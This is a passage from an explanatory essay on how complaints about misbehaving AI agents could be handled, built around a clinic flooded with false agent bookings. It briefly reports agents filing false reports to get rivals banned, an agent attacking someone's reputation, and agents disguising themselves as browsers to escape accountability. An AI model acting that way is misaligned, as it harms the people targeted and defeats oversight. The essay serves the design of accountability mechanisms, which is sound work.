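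The company that supplies the clinic's booking software may be the best place to start. It could put a "report false booking" button beside each appointment, which would work for a receptionist as "report spam" does for the retired teacher. The software would attach the time, the IP address and any signature. A company whose software is used by many clinics could also compare operators' complaint rates. If one operator's agents make 50,000 bookings in a month and draw 25 complaints, while another's make 2,000 and draw 20, the counts are similar but the rates are 0.05% and 1%.

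The company should divide the number of complaints by the number of bookings rather than page requests, because an agent that loads more pages per booking would otherwise have a lower complaint rate for the same conduct. It would also need to keep a record of past complaints, because an operator that learns which clinics complain could avoid them and continue the same conduct at the others, as spammers do when they remove complainants from a list.

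The model developer should probably receive these reports but not run the feedback loop. It can cut off an agent's access to the model, but as Chocron and colleagues point out, it sees the calls to its model and not what the agent does in the outside world.

### Trusted reporters and false complaints

Someone could misuse any of these channels by reporting genuine bookings as false to get a competitor's agent banned. *Comment on Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, a submission about AI agents from the anti-abuse group M3AAWG to the American standards agency NIST, warns that adversaries may be able to poison the feedback loops behind spam filters.

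Agents could also file false complaints themselves. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a simulated environment in which agents can report one another. The researchers check whether an agent's stated reasoning shows that it reported a rival to gain a competitive advantage, such as moving up a leaderboard by getting the rival banned.

Trusted reporters would work for AI agents too, because an operator can learn whose reports are accurate whether they concern spam or an agent's bookings. Chocron and colleagues would let model hosts accept tracing requests only from authorised bodies acting for victims. The host would verify each request, limit how many a body could send and keep a record for auditors. This would protect users from strangers who want to know who runs an agent.

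But the clinic would then need an organization willing to take its case. The police are unlikely to prioritize 400 false bookings, but the clinic's web host or booking software company might be more willing to help. For ordinary complaints, an operator should also accept reports directly from victims, since the sender's name made no significant difference in Çetin and colleagues' experiment.

### Penalties that spare the patients

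If the clinic blocks an operator's signing key instead of a broadband company's addresses, it turns away only that operator's agents, and patients can still book through a browser. If many websites did this, the operator's users would notice that their agents could no longer book anything and would complain to the operator. Blocklists put pressure on internet providers in the same way.

An operator can avoid the penalty by no longer signing its agents' requests. Its agents would then look like people using Chrome, as several leading agents already do, and the penalty would fall only on operators honest enough to identify themselves. So websites also need to treat identified agents better than anonymous ones.

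Two proposals by overlapping groups of researchers would do this. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests that services limit what visitors without an ID can do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) proposes separate "agent channels" that make a service easier for agents to use. During an incident, the service could close that channel and leave the one for people open. Similarly, the clinic could let signed agents book immediately and ask everyone else to confirm by text message. That would be a small nuisance for patients, but it would have stopped bookings with phone numbers that nobody answers.

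The penalty would still be weak against the most popular agents, because a clinic whose patients rely on one wouldn't want to block it. Network operators have the same difficulty with large companies. In the discussion Grobecker started, one participant wanted to penalise the biggest cloud companies as well as small ones for ignoring complaints, but another expected any such policy to fail, as earlier attempts had.

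### Where agents differ from networks

Many agents can share a few cloud addresses, and Yu (2026) notes in *Network Trust Framework for AI Agents* that a network may have little information beyond addresses and connections. In email, source ports and signing domains helped distinguish senders who shared an address. A signing key and an exact time would do the same for agents. If the agent didn't sign its requests, the clinic has to hope that the cloud host will find the customer and pass the complaint on.

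Responsibility is also more divided, so each party can tell the clinic to try another. The fairest rule would require whoever receives a complaint to pass it to someone who can act, as Yu and Kwan proposed for abuse contacts in APNIC's region.

M3AAWG's comment to NIST recommends that every agent have a designated owner who approves its use and oversees its behaviour. Complaints could go to that person. When agents delegate work to other agents, someone must also be able to trace the work back. *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Sarker, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every action be traceable to both the agent that took it and whoever authorised it, but leaves the method of recording this to others.

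An abuse desk can usually open a phishing page and see the problem, but an operator that gives its agent the same task again may see it make one booking and stop. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that agents combine tools and outside data as they work, so the conditions that led to an incident may never have existed in testing. An operator that can't reproduce the clinic's problem therefore shouldn't conclude that the complaint is false. It should check its record of the original session, if it still has one. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. A booking agent may not count as high-risk, in which case this requirement wouldn't apply.

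Stopping the agent that made the bookings may not be enough either. The newsletter AI Frontiers points out that agents can split into separate versions, merge, or run as identical copies. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests linking each agent's ID to the IDs of the agents it creates, so an operator could check whether related agents were doing the same thing.

The harm can also be over before anyone reads the complaint. The agent made its last booking on Sunday night, and the clinic's staff noticed on Monday. M3AAWG recommends "circuit breakers" that automatically cut off an agent's access, and alerts when the agent exceeds a limit, such as a maximum number of failed actions. An operator could easily set such a limit for bookings at one clinic.

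A complaint could also trigger a narrow automatic response, in which the operator stops all its agents from visiting the clinic's website until someone has investigated. This would be much like unsubscribing from a newsletter, so a website owner who wants agents to stay away shouldn't have to prove harm. The owner would only have to prove control of the website, for instance by publishing a DNS record as senders do for Yahoo's feedback loop, so a rival couldn't easily make the request. If the complaint turned out to be mistaken, a few patients would have to make their own bookings for a day. (A website can already ask automated visitors to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but nothing forces them to obey.)

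This wouldn't help someone like Shambaugh, whose reputation an agent attacked on a website he didn't control. It also wouldn't remove the false appointments from the clinic's diary. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "rollbacks", ways to undo what an agent did. Here the operator could use the booking references to cancel the appointments, but other actions are harder to reverse.

Finally, the accused operator may hold the only full record of the session, and that record may show that it was at fault. Several proposals would make such a record harder to alter:

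- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, define a common format for an agent's messages, tool use and results, with times and a session number. A digital signature would reveal later changes. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months.
- M3AAWG recommends storing logs outside the agent's own system and protecting them with hashes.
- Maintainer (2026), in *Agent Record*, proposes that independent witnesses countersign a registry's logs and publish their signatures elsewhere, so nobody has to trust the registry.

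These methods can show that someone changed a record, but they can't guarantee that the operator recorded everything, and they don't give the clinic a right to see the record. The clinic may not need to see it, though. If the clinic kept the 400 signed requests, the operator could hardly claim that its agent had made only one booking, unless someone had stolen the signing key. An independent examiner could compare the two sets of records without showing the clinic the user's private instructions.

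Yu's framework would make that comparison easier because the records on both sides would share an index. But it needs special gateways, and Yu expects early use in sectors like government, finance and industry, so a small clinic is unlikely to benefit soon.

### What the proposals say about complaints

Most of these proposals would help an operator identify an agent or reconstruct what it did, but fewer deal with what happens when a stranger complains.

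*IDs for AI Systems* comes closest to describing an abuse desk. In one scenario, an agent shows its ID to every service it uses, then malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums and overloading websites. The services block it, but it could move on to others, so they also use the ID to notify the deployer, the company that runs the agent. The deployer sees that several reports concern the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down.

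Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the deployer may not respond. They also warn that a forged ID could lead to accusations against innocent people who lack the means to defend themselves, so an ID shouldn't be the only evidence. They recommend limited trials, mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, such as in financial transactions.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses how to collect incident reports, filter out worthless ones and respond to the rest at scale. It suggests that agents could report other agents, since they may witness harm that people miss. Chan and colleagues see the reports mainly as a way to improve safety practices. They note that some civil society groups already collect reports of AI incidents, but no mechanism commits governments or companies to respond. They expect that accountability will probably require government intervention. That fits the history of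 network abuse, in which published contacts and standard reports didn't make reluctant operators act.

M3AAWG asks NIST for a framework for responding to agent incidents, with severity levels, rules for internal notification and reviews afterwards. The framework would also require formal reports of serious incidents in regulated or safety-critical settings. These measures would help a company handle an incident it knew about, but the clinic would still need a way to tell the company.

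Chan and colleagues leave open who should respond when someone runs an agent on their own computer. The agent still needs an internet connection, so the broadband company or cloud host that provides it could respond as a last resort, as it does with network abuse. It can identify the customer and warn or suspend them. It already has an abuse desk for this purpose, although the desk would probably handle spam reports before the clinic's complaint.
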